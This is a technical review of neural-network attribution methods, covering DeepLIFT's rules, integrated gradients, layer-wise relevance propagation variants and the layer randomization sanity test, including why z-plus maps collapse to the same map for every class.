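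The RevealCancel rule separates the positive contributions to the activation's input, with sum P, from the negative ones, with sum N. It measures the effect of P both before and after adding N, and takes the average:

effect of P = ½ [f(z0 + P) − f(z0)] + ½ [f(z0 + N + P) − f(z0 + N)].

Swapping P and N in this expression gives the effect of N. In the example, z0 = 0, P = 1 and N = −3. The effect of P is ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (0 − 0) = 0.5, and the effect of N is ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (0 − 1) = −0.5. The two effects still add up to the ReLU's actual change of 0. Since the network subtracts the ReLU's output, i1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and i2 scores 0.5.

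RevealCancel computes a small-scale Shapley value, which in game theory is the average effect of adding a participant over every order in which the participants could join. Exact Shapley values for an image would require far too many orders, but RevealCancel has only two groups per activation and therefore two orders.

Researchers disagree about whether (0.5, 0.5) is the better answer. Shrikumar and colleagues call the other result misleading because both inputs matter. Sundararajan and colleagues, discussing the same function at the same point, find the preference "somewhat subjective" because i1 is the critical input. A small change to i2 would not change the output there. But both methods are meant to explain a change from a reference at which both inputs are absent. This favors the equal split, because the output could not have risen without i2.

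In this example, RevealCancel passes a signal through a ReLU that is off at both the reference and the input. That is useful if the ReLU is off because two meaningful inputs cancelled. If the ReLU's threshold filters out noise, RevealCancel may give the noise nonzero scores, while the Rescale rule gives it zero.

### Tests on digits and simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, using a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy and a black reference image. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They scored each pixel for both the original and target classes, then erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), choosing those whose score for the original class most exceeded their score for the target class. Over 1,000 images, they measured how far the network's output shifted toward the target class.

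DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted it most, and replacing RevealCancel with the Rescale rule worsened the results. Guided backpropagation did poorly, probably because it discards negative signals and so separates the classes badly. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input. Averaging over the path should have helped if saturation were common in this network, so the researchers conclude that saturation is rare on MNIST. DeepLIFT's advantage must therefore come mostly from its treatment of cancelling inputs, and the test is not evidence that finite differences solve saturation in practice.

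The second test used artificial DNA, for which the right answer is known. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short patterns in the DNA called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer to predict whether a sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1, and whether it contained TAL1. The reference input held the background frequency of each letter at every position.

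On the question about both motifs, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 motif a score of zero or less. This failure is expected because the question requires a logical AND, which resembles min(i1, i2). Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected the error. Guided backpropagation times input did not miss these motifs, but it gave TAL1 positive scores on the question about GATA1 alone.

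Scores from gradient times input and guided backpropagation also jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a motif reasonably well, and then differed little between good matches and better ones. As a result, these methods sometimes gave too much importance to a chance resemblance to a motif.

Unlike on MNIST, using RevealCancel everywhere was not the best choice. The maps were cleaner with the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional units act as motif detectors, so whatever reaches a detector that does not fire is probably noise. The explanation fits the behavior of the two rules, but they chose the combination after comparing three versions on this simulation. Someone with a different architecture would have to decide which layers filter noise and which combine evidence. (DeepLIFT's maps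 also passed a later test, in which Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights of the later layers.)

### The dispute over implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. The ordinary chain rule guarantees that a derivative does not depend on the intermediate steps used to compute it, but they argue that finite differences have no such guarantee.

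The formula they give for this has a single intermediate quantity, and in that case the finite differences simply cancel and the rule holds. The trouble begins when several inputs meet at one unit. The finite differences then fix the total change but not how to divide it, and the division depends on where in the network the thresholds are. Their example consists of two networks,

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

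The inner parts differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both outputs are 0, so f and g are the same function. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. The rules above give the following scores for x1 and x2:

| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

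In f, the outer ReLU receives −1 at the reference and 1 at the input, so its multiplier is ½, which halves both scores. In g, the threshold of 1 applies only to x1. The first ReLU's multiplier is 2/3 and the outer ReLU's is 1, so only x1's score is reduced.

RevealCancel happens to agree on this pair, but it is not invariant either. Suppose the network for min(i1, i2) first computed i1 − i2 in a separate linear unit, which passed the result unchanged to the ReLU unit. At (1, 3), the ReLU unit would then have a single input that changed by −2, so the rule could no longer treat the +1 from i1 and the −3 from i2 separately. The scores would change from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), although the extra unit does not affect the network's output.

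The Rescale rule doesn't have this problem in networks with only one layer of activations, because it then equals integrated gradients. For example, in the second version of Network A, y = (i1 + i2) − ReLU(i1 + i2 − 1), the ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its multiplier is ½. So i1 and i2 each score 1 − ½ = 0.5, as in the first version. Guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution both gave the two versions different scores.

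Shrikumar and colleagues do not address the objection by name. They argue for discrete steps on the grounds that the gradient describes the network's behavior only at one point, while someone asking why an output occurred wants to know how the network behaves over a range of inputs. Discrete steps cover that range in a single pass, without jumps in the scores. This is a good argument against the plain gradient, but not against integrated gradients, which cover the same range and are invariant. Shrikumar and colleagues object to integrated gradients because of the computation the integral requires and the result for min(i1, i2).

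Another defense of DeepLIFT is that an explanation should describe the computation a network performs, not just the function it computes. This is reasonable for someone studying the network's hidden units, but less convincing for scores meant to measure how much x2 lowered the output, because f and g give the same output for every input.

The plain gradient is also invariant, so Sundararajan and colleagues combine invariance with other requirements. They cite a theorem from economics on cost sharing, which shows that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy invariance, conservation and two further conditions. One is that a feature the function does not depend on scores zero. The other is that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions. They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable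 features equally. However, averages over several paths can also meet all these requirements, and the Shapley values, which give (0.5, 0.5) for the minimum, are one such average. The requirements therefore exclude DeepLIFT but do not settle the question that RevealCancel was meant to answer.

The violation seems mild in ordinary feedforward networks, because the Rescale rule closely matched integrated gradients in the tests by Ancona and colleagues.

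### Choosing and shifting the reference

Every score depends on the reference. A feature that equals its reference value always scores zero, because both methods multiply by the difference between the two. With a black reference image, a dog's black nose cannot receive any credit for the classification "dog".

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero. An output near zero is not enough, because tiny changes to a picture of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and attributions that used this picture as the reference would partly describe the altered microscope. For text they use a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any word but works because unimportant words tend to have small vectors.

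The documentation for Kundaje Lab's original *DeepLIFT* software suggests choosing a reference that keeps the properties the user does not care about and scrambles the others. For a classifier of small photographs, using a blurred copy of the image as the reference made the outlines of objects stand out. A black reference gave more confusing maps, possibly because the network also responded to color.

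For DNA models, a convenient reference is a shuffled copy of the input sequence. *Tutorial A3* in the documentation for tangermeme, a software package for analyzing genomics models, uses shuffles that preserve how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs but destroy the motifs. With one shuffled reference, some letters inside a motif score zero because the shuffle happened to put the same letter there. Averaging over more references removes these gaps. In the tutorial's example, the scores for two copies of the same motif became more similar as the number of references rose from 1 to 50, with diminishing returns. The tutorial cautions that nobody knows which reference is best, in part because there is no clear way to evaluate one.

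Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether attributions stay the same under an input change that should not affect them. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0. To cancel this shift m exactly, they changed each first-layer bias from b to b − w · m. The two networks therefore have the same weights, hidden activations and outputs.

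The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input gave different maps because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values. Integrated gradients gave different maps when the reference was a vector of zeros, but identical maps when it was a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in each dataset. When the shift was a checkered pattern, the maps differed with the black reference too. The researchers also constructed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. None of these shifts affected PatternAttribution, which relies on covariances.

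These results are less damaging to integrated gradients than they look. The vector of zeros is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second, so the maps differ because they compare the input with different reference images. Likewise, after the checkered shift, a uniformly dark image no longer corresponds to a uniformly dark image in the original encoding. Shifting the reference by the same m as the data leaves every difference from the reference unchanged, along with the attributions. Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but the same holds for it because the hidden units' reference activations would not change.

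In practice, people can still choose the wrong reference. They often set it to zero by default, but preprocessing commonly subtracts the average from the data, so zero then means an average image rather than a black one. Someone might notice the mistake in a picture, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that it could easily go undetected in audio or text, where nobody can check an attribution map by eye.

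### Max-pooling, products and gates

DeepLIFT's rules cover weighted sums and functions of one input, but max pooling, which takes the largest of several inputs, is neither. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues assigned the whole change in a max-pooling layer's output to the unit that is largest for the actual input. Suppose that two units have the values 5 and 2 at the reference and 1 and 2 at the input. The maximum falls from 5 to 2, but the second unit, now the largest, has not changed, so the rule would divide −3 by 0. Using the ordinary gradient avoids the division but leaves the −3 unassigned, so the scores no longer add up. The problem cannot occur if all units in the pooling window have the same reference value. According to Kundaje Lab, it has rarely mattered in practice. The SHAP library, a widely used attribution package, can also assign the change to the unit that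 was largest at the reference.

Products are more troublesome. LSTMs multiply their memory by gates, and attention layers multiply vectors by attention weights, so results for DeepLIFT on language models depend on how the software treats these operations. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). With the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The Rescale rule handles the two ReLUs, but the product needs a rule of its own:

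| Treatment of the product | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of the other factor's two values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First factor as a fixed weight | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, for comparison | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The ordinary gradient counts the joint effect twice. Ancona and colleagues applied this version to an LSTM that classifies film reviews, and found that DeepLIFT's results differed from those of integrated gradients and were not meaningful.

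The second treatment, from the 2016 preprint, sets each factor's multiplier to the average of the other factor's reference and actual values, which always preserves the total. The third treats a gate as a constant weight and gives all the credit to the signal it multiplies. It preserves the total here only because the second factor is zero at the reference. Kundaje Lab notes that a comparison of attribution methods on text used this treatment and ranked DeepLIFT among the most effective, but adds that DeepLIFT was not designed for gates. The SHAP library instead uses a rule based on Shapley values, which gives the gate a share of the credit.

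### Software and convergence checks

Most people who use DeepLIFT today run a version without RevealCancel. The *Algorithm Descriptions* in the documentation for Captum, a PyTorch attribution library, list only the Rescale rule, with RevealCancel planned for a later release. The SHAP library and tangermeme also use the Rescale rule. RevealCancel is hard to add because these libraries override gradients, as Ancona and colleagues proposed, and a single override cannot separate positive and negative contributions. The combination of rules that worked best on the simulated DNA is the default for genomics in Kundaje Lab's own software, but it supports fewer architectures.

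These libraries also offer a method called DeepLIFT SHAP or DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's scores over many references. The averages approximate Shapley values, assuming the features are independent and the Rescale rule's linear version of the network is accurate.

Unsupported operations can produce wrong scores without causing an error. tangermeme keeps a list of nonlinear operations and treats all others as linear, so a custom activation function gets its ordinary gradient. Captum supports a limited set of activations and cannot access the operations inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM and similar recurrent layers.

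The remedy is to check conservation. For each pair of input and reference, tangermeme computes the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output, and prints a warning if the gap is too large. This gap is called the convergence delta, a misleading name because nothing converges. In the tutorial's example, a model that predicts where proteins bind to DNA, the gaps were about one millionth or less on a CPU and up to 0.0005 on a GPU, which calculates less precisely. With the Rescale rule switched off and the ordinary gradient used at the ReLUs, the gaps grew to between 1.8 and 12.1.

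That last result is also some evidence that finite differences matter in a realistic network, since the ordinary gradient missed the total by a wide margin. But a small gap shows only that the scores add up to about the right total. In the product example, three of the four treatments have no gap, yet the share of the credit they give x1 ranges from zero to three quarters.

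## Layer-wise relevance propagation and the layer randomization test

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides a network's output among its inputs. Unlike DeepLIFT, which divides a change in the output, it needs no reference input. LRP starts from the score of the chosen class and works backward. At each layer, every unit splits its relevance, the amount assigned to it, among the units in the layer below. There are many rules for this split, and some of the most popular give almost the same map for every class because of a general property of products of non-negative matrices.

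### Basic, alpha-beta and z-plus rules

In a unit with the weighted sum zj = Σ wji xi + bj, the product wji xi is the contribution of input i. The basic rule divides the unit's relevance Rj in proportion to these contributions, so input i receives in total

Ri = Σj (wji xi / zj) · Rj.

The bias bj absorbs its share of the relevance. If positive and negative contributions almost cancel, zj is close to zero and the shares become very large, so software often adds a small constant ε to the denominator.

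The alpha-beta rule treats the two signs separately:

Ri = Σj (α · pji / Pj − β · nji / Nj) · Rj.

Here pji is the contribution of input i if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and nji is the size of the contribution if it is negative and 0 otherwise. Pj and Nj are the sums of these over all inputs to unit j, including the bias. Setting α − β = 1 preserves the total relevance of a unit that has contributions of both signs. A common choice is α = 2 and β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative contributions and gives the positive-only rule, also called the z-plus rule.

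Suppose a unit has contributions of 3, 1 and −1, no bias, and a relevance of 3. The basic rule gives its inputs 3, 1 and −1. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives 4.5, 1.5 and −3, and z-plus gives 2.25, 0.75 and 0. Under each rule, the scores add up to the unit's relevance of 3.

### Closed ReLUs and the link to the gradient

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input. Suppose every unit j in some layer has relevance Rj = xj · gj, where xj is its activation and gj is the derivative of the output with respect to xj. This holds at the output, where the derivative is 1. If unit j is on, xj equals zj, so Rj / zj = gj and the unit passes xi · wji · gj to input i. If it is off, xj is 0, so it passes on no relevance. Summing over all units gives xi times the derivative of the output with respect to xi, so the formula also holds for the layer below. Repeating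 this step extends it to the input.

Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out this equivalence in 2016, and Sixt and colleagues therefore classify the basic rule as a gradient method. The equivalence does not hold for Hao's hand-built LSTMs because they contain tanh functions and products, and the two methods got different scores on them.

The alpha-beta and z-plus rules send no relevance through closed ReLUs, even though their formulas contain no ReLU gate. A unit that is off has an activation of 0, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and receives no relevance from it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, interpret such a unit as one that detects no feature. In Network A at (1, 1), the hidden unit contributes −1 · 0 = 0 to the output, so all three rules give both inputs a score of 0, as the gradient does. In Network B,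 the output is 0, so there is no relevance to distribute.

The rules give different attributions for the other version of Network A, y = (i1 + i2) − ReLU(i1 + i2 − 1), where the ReLU is on. The basic rule again gives (0, 0), because the hidden unit passes −1 back to each input and cancels the direct contributions. Z-plus ignores the hidden unit because its contribution is negative, and gives the ideal attribution of (0.5, 0.5). Z-plus therefore violates implementation invariance, as PatternAttribution does on the same pair of networks.

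### The deep Taylor justification

Many ways of splitting relevance preserve the total, so choosing one requires a further justification. Montavon and colleagues proposed one in 2017, deep Taylor decomposition, which PatternAttribution also builds on. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) reconstruct it step by step in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*.

A first-order Taylor expansion describes a function f around a point r:

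f(x) = f(r) + Σ (xi − ri) · ∂f/∂xi.

This expansion is exact for a ReLU network if x and r lie in the same linear region. If f(r) is also zero, r is a root point, and the terms of the sum divide the whole output among the inputs. Root points of an entire network are hard to find, and the nearest one may be almost indistinguishable from x, so deep Taylor decomposition expands one unit at a time. It starts from the unit's input x and moves in a direction v until the weighted sum reaches zero. Expanding around that root point gives input i the fraction wi vi / Σ wk vk of the unit's relevance.

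Each direction produces a different rule. The table shows four of these rules applied to the unit above, with weights (3, 1, −1) and all inputs equal to 1.

| Rule | Direction v | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | the input x | 3, 1, −1 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | x, doubled where the weight is positive | 2.57, 0.86, −0.43 |
| Z-plus | x where the weight is positive, 0 elsewhere | 2.25, 0.75, 0 |
| W-squared | the weights w | 2.45, 0.27, 0.27 |

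Montavon and colleagues recommended z-plus for layers that follow a ReLU, because its root points contain no negative values, which a ReLU could never output. They recommended w-squared for inputs that can be negative. W-squared ignores activations, so using it in every layer would pass relevance through closed ReLUs and give (0.5, 0.5) in Network A. The recommended use of w-squared only divides the relevance that z-plus has already passed down, and z-plus passes none down in Network A. Deep Taylor decomposition does not cover the general alpha-beta rule.

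The theory restricts the choice very little. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a root point is valid, so the root point must still lie in the same linear region as the input. They tested the four rules on a small random network with three layers of ten ReLUs, using 1,000 inputs, and no rule kept all its root points in the input's linear region. With the gamma rule, only 38.7% of the root points even had the same gradient as the input.

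They also show that if valid root points stay fixed while the input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point. If valid root points move with the input, their derivatives enter the formula, and a suitable choice of root points can then produce any attribution. Smooth activations such as softplus would remove the restriction to one linear region, but every layer would add another order of derivatives, and nobody knows how these long chains of derivatives behave.

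A rule may work well even if its derivation fails, but then the case for it has to come from experiments.

### The randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the layer randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when random numbers replace the weights. The cascading version of the test randomizes the output layer, then also the layer below it, and so on down to the input, and compares the new map with the original after each step. A second version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

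They ran the test on Inception v3, which they randomized in 17 steps, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing images. The gradient map changed quickly. Guided backpropagation's map hardly changed even when much of the network was random. (Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that had exaggerated this result for the early layers, but they confirmed that randomizing the last layer leaves the map the same.)

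Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, so a bird in the photograph stayed visible in their maps after several steps of randomization. But the signs of the scores changed almost at once, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. Whether these methods pass the test therefore depends on whether one compares signed scores or only their magnitudes.

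Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. The researchers compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, which looks similarly convincing although the detector uses no network.

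They did not test z-plus or the alpha-beta rule. Sixt and colleagues did, and found that most modified backward rules fail.

### Why products of non-negative matrices collapse

For a given input, z-plus multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the fraction of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i below it. The map for the whole network is then

map = Z1 · Z2 · ... · Zn · r,

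where r contains the relevance at the output. None of these fractions can be negative.

A small example shows the consequence. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix,

Z = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first upper unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first lower unit, and the second upper unit sends only 40% there. Multiplying Z by itself shows where relevance ends up after several layers:

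| Layers | Share reaching the first input from the first output | Share reaching the first input from the second output | Cosine similarity of the two maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.838 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 | 0.984 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.99999 |

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Each layer shrinks the gap between the two shares to 30% of its previous size. After five layers, the map is about (0.57, 0.43) whichever output one explains.

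A matrix whose columns all point in the same direction has rank one, and multiplying it by any vector gives a multiple of that direction. Once the product of the lower layers' matrices has rank one, the layers above can change only the scale and sign of the attribution map. Researchers normally rescale maps before displaying them, which leaves only a possible change of sign.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Geometrically, their proof starts with the cone spanned by the columns of the first matrix. Every column of the next product is a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside this cone. The cone therefore narrows with each multiplication and converges to a single line.

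Negative entries can prevent this. If the 0.4 in the example becomes −0.4, each multiplication also rotates the vectors, and the two columns of the product never line up, no matter how many layers there are.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Products of non-negative matrices approached rank one exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their columns pointed in the same direction to within numerical precision. Setting half the entries to zero slowed the convergence only a little.

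### Results on three networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, using 200 validation images. They compared maps by structural similarity, a standard measure of image similarity that is 1 for identical images.

The first test compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. The similarity was very close to 1 for z-plus and the other collapsing methods, and between about 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked identical. Randomizing the weights layer by layer, starting from the last layer, separated the methods into the same two groups. The collapsing methods' maps stayed similar to the originals even after some convolutional layers had been randomized.

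The third test measured the collapse directly. Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with two random vectors, passed both down to the input, and calculated their cosine similarity at each layer. They used five random vectors per image. If the similarity approaches 1, the layers below are erasing the signal's information. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, though the effect was weaker for one setting of the alpha-beta rule. For z-plus, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the small network.

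| Method | Backward matrices | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | mixed signs | no |
| Z-plus | non-negative | yes, among the fastest |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | mixed signs, more weight on the positive part | yes |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | mixed signs, almost balanced | weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| PatternNet | patterns | yes, among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | patterns times weights | yes, more slowly |
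| DeepLIFT | mixed signs | no |
| DeepLIFT without sign mixing | two separate chains | yes |

The alpha-beta rows show that a few negative entries are not enough to prevent the collapse. Raising α and β reduces it on VGG-16 but also makes the maps noisier.

Guided backpropagation, deconvnet and RectGrad also fail the layer randomization test, but they apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so their backward pass is not a plain matrix product and the theorem does not cover them. They partially recover the input image, which explains their behavior better.

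### PatternNet's patterns and DeepLIFT's signs

PatternNet's matrices can contain negative numbers, so its collapse needs another explanation. A unit's linear pattern is the covariance matrix of its inputs multiplied by its weights, then rescaled. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same covariance matrix, a procedure known as power iteration, turns the vector toward the direction in which the data vary most. Calculating a pattern is one step of this procedure, so the patterns of different units in a layer turn toward the same direction.

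A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors along its main directions. A rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value, so the ratio of the largest to the second largest shows how close a matrix is to rank one. In nearly all of the VGG-16 pattern matrices, this ratio was more than 6. If the main directions of successive layers lined up perfectly, a ratio of 6 per layer would grow to 6⁵ = 7,776 after five layers.

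This may be partly intended in PatternNet, since its purpose is to recover the direction of the signal. It is harder to justify in PatternAttribution, which is meant to show how much each input contributed to a particular class. Sixt and colleagues have no proof for PatternAttribution, because multiplying patterns and weights entry by entry makes the matrices hard to analyze. Their evidence comes from one set of patterns for one network.

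DeepLIFT also separates positive and negative contributions, but it lets them influence each other. In its rule for linear layers, the positive signal at a lower unit combines positive signals from above that pass through positive weights with negative signals that pass through negative weights. To test whether this interaction prevents the collapse, Sixt and colleagues removed it, so that positive signals passed only through positive weights and negative signals only through negative ones. The altered method collapsed about as fast as z-plus.

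This result is the best evidence for their explanation, because they predicted it from the theorem and changed only one part of the method. The explanation also fits the basic rule, which keeps the weights' signs and does not collapse. Neither result shows whether a method can get a signal past closed ReLUs. DeepLIFT can and the basic rule cannot, but both depend on the last layers.

### Dense layers, convolutions and pooling

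How far a map collapses depends on how much each layer mixes different parts of the image. A fully connected layer links every input to every output and meets the theorem's conditions directly. A 1 × 1 convolution combines channels only within each position, so the signal collapses separately at each one, and later layers can still make one area of the map brighter than another. Overlapping 3 × 3 convolutions mix neighboring positions, so the collapse spreads across the image, though more slowly than in fully connected layers.

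This suggests using different rules in different layers. A popular composite recommended by Kohlbrenner and colleagues applies the basic rule in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, the last three layers are fully connected, so the composite removes the collapse where mixing is strongest. Its maps change with the class and when the weights are randomized.

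But the change is coarse, because when the signal reaches the convolutional layers, it can only brighten or darken whole areas of the map, not affect which details stand out within them. Sixt and Landgraf explain that if the last convolutional layer produces an 8 × 8 grid, the layers above it can only rescale the map in an 8 × 8 grid. So the composite may show that the "cat" output relies on the left half of a photograph, but the whiskers it highlights there would probably stand out for any class.

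In ResNet-50, the composite helps much less. Only the last layer is fully connected, and the network averages each channel over the whole image just before it, so the backward gradient is the same at every position. The final convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few 3 × 3 convolutions connect every position to every other. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps still collapsed across the whole image.

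Architecture can also hide the problem. Arras and colleagues tested z-plus on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and found that it did well at highlighting the objects relevant to each question. They suggested that the collapse might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network to 93.5% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. The map changed with the question, but showed no visible difference when they kept the question and explained a wrong answer, such as "sphere" instead of "cube".

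This happens because the network attaches the question to every pair of image positions, so the question affects which units become active in the forward pass. Z-plus uses these activations, so it finds the right object. But the answer depends on the last layers, which do not affect the map, so a map can closely match a human's outline of the relevant object without explaining the answer.

### When low-level features are enough

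Few people noticed how insensitive the maps are. Sixt and colleagues suggest that users tend to blame the network for a strange map because nobody knows what the correct map would be. Most pictures in standard image collections also show only one object, so a map that does not depend on the class still highlights the right object.

The failure may not matter much for some purposes. Böhle and colleagues used z-plus to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt and colleagues think this may be acceptable, because local low-level features can predict the disease and the scans contain no conflicting evidence, as the disease affects the whole brain. The map would still be poor evidence of how the classifier weighs these features, because its last layers determine the weighting. A doctor comparing two possible diagnoses from one scan would also face the same problem as with a picture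 containing both a cat and a dog.

### Contrastive variants

Several researchers noticed that z-plus maps do not depend on the class and tried to fix this by subtraction. Contrastive LRP, by Gu and colleagues, computes one map for the chosen class and another for all other classes, and scales both to the same total. It then subtracts the second map from the first and keeps only the positive values.

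In the 2 × 2 example, the maps for the two outputs differ by about (0.002, −0.002) after five layers. Subtracting one from the other and scaling up the result gives a class-sensitive map, because it changes sign when one explains the other output. But the two original maps are nearly identical, and each additional layer makes the difference between them smaller. Sixt and colleagues conclude that subtraction does not fix the underlying collapse.

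Contrastive Excitation Backprop applies the z-plus rule twice in the last fully connected layer, once with the layer's weights and once with their signs reversed, and passes down the difference. This introduces negative numbers at the top of the network and makes the maps more sensitive to the class. However, the layers below still use non-negative matrices, so if the network ended in several fully connected layers, the signal would collapse before it reached the convolutional layers.

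### Objections to the randomization test

Binder and colleagues argue that researchers should not use the randomization test to rank methods. (Binder and four of the colleagues helped to invent LRP.) They compared the randomization test with one that replaces the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image, one after another, with blurred copies and measures how far the prediction falls. Across 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better on this second test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomization test had ranked the gradient methods above guided backpropagation.

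One explanation Binder and colleagues give is that noisy maps score well on the test. Structural similarity depends on the covariance of the two maps, which is zero if they are unrelated. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score without explaining anything. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good score may have nothing to do with sensitivity to the weights. Binder and colleagues prove that rank correlation and squared error have the same flaw.

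They also point out that randomizing the top layers leaves the activations below unchanged, so even a good map should stay partly the same. If a patch of grass does not affect the output of the lower layers, it cannot affect the network's output, whatever the upper weights are. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By their theorem, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger one.

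Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones because most of the signal bypassed that layer. An attribution map that hardly changed would therefore be correct in this case.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of the digit. They designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the obvious one. In one task, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. After they trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object,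 while maps from a random network highlighted both objects.

This shows that guided backpropagation does reflect training, at least on such tasks. But training changed the convolutional layers as well as the last layer, so the convolutional layers themselves may have stopped responding to baboons. A map that ignores the last layers could therefore have produced the same result. The experiment also did not include z-plus.

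Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. They averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise before comparing maps, and randomized the layers from the input upward. As Binder and colleagues would predict, the gradient methods did worse than before, while z-plus and guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap between methods only fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to account for a small part of the difference.

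Hedström and colleagues' second version of the test measures the entropy of the scores instead of comparing maps. Entropy is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values, and the test checks how much it rises after the whole network is randomized. None of the ten methods was best on every task, so the researchers conclude that all ten perform poorly in absolute terms.

These objections make small differences in the test's scores hard to interpret, but they do little to defend z-plus. Noise can make a bad method look good, but it can't raise the similarity of a z-plus map to 1. The unchanged lower layers explain why similarity stays above zero, but not why it is nearly perfect. Z-plus also fails the test of explaining a different class, which uses no random weights. Binder and colleagues themselves accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects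 a map. Their blurring test shows that insensitive methods can find pixels that matter to the prediction, which is unsurprising if most photographs show a single object.

### Relevance propagation as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass of these rules as a game in which two players move from the output toward the input. At each unit, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop and where to go next, and moving through a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The players' best strategies determine how likely each path through the network is. An input's attribution is the weight of the paths that reach it on one player's turn, minus the weight of those that reach it on the other's.

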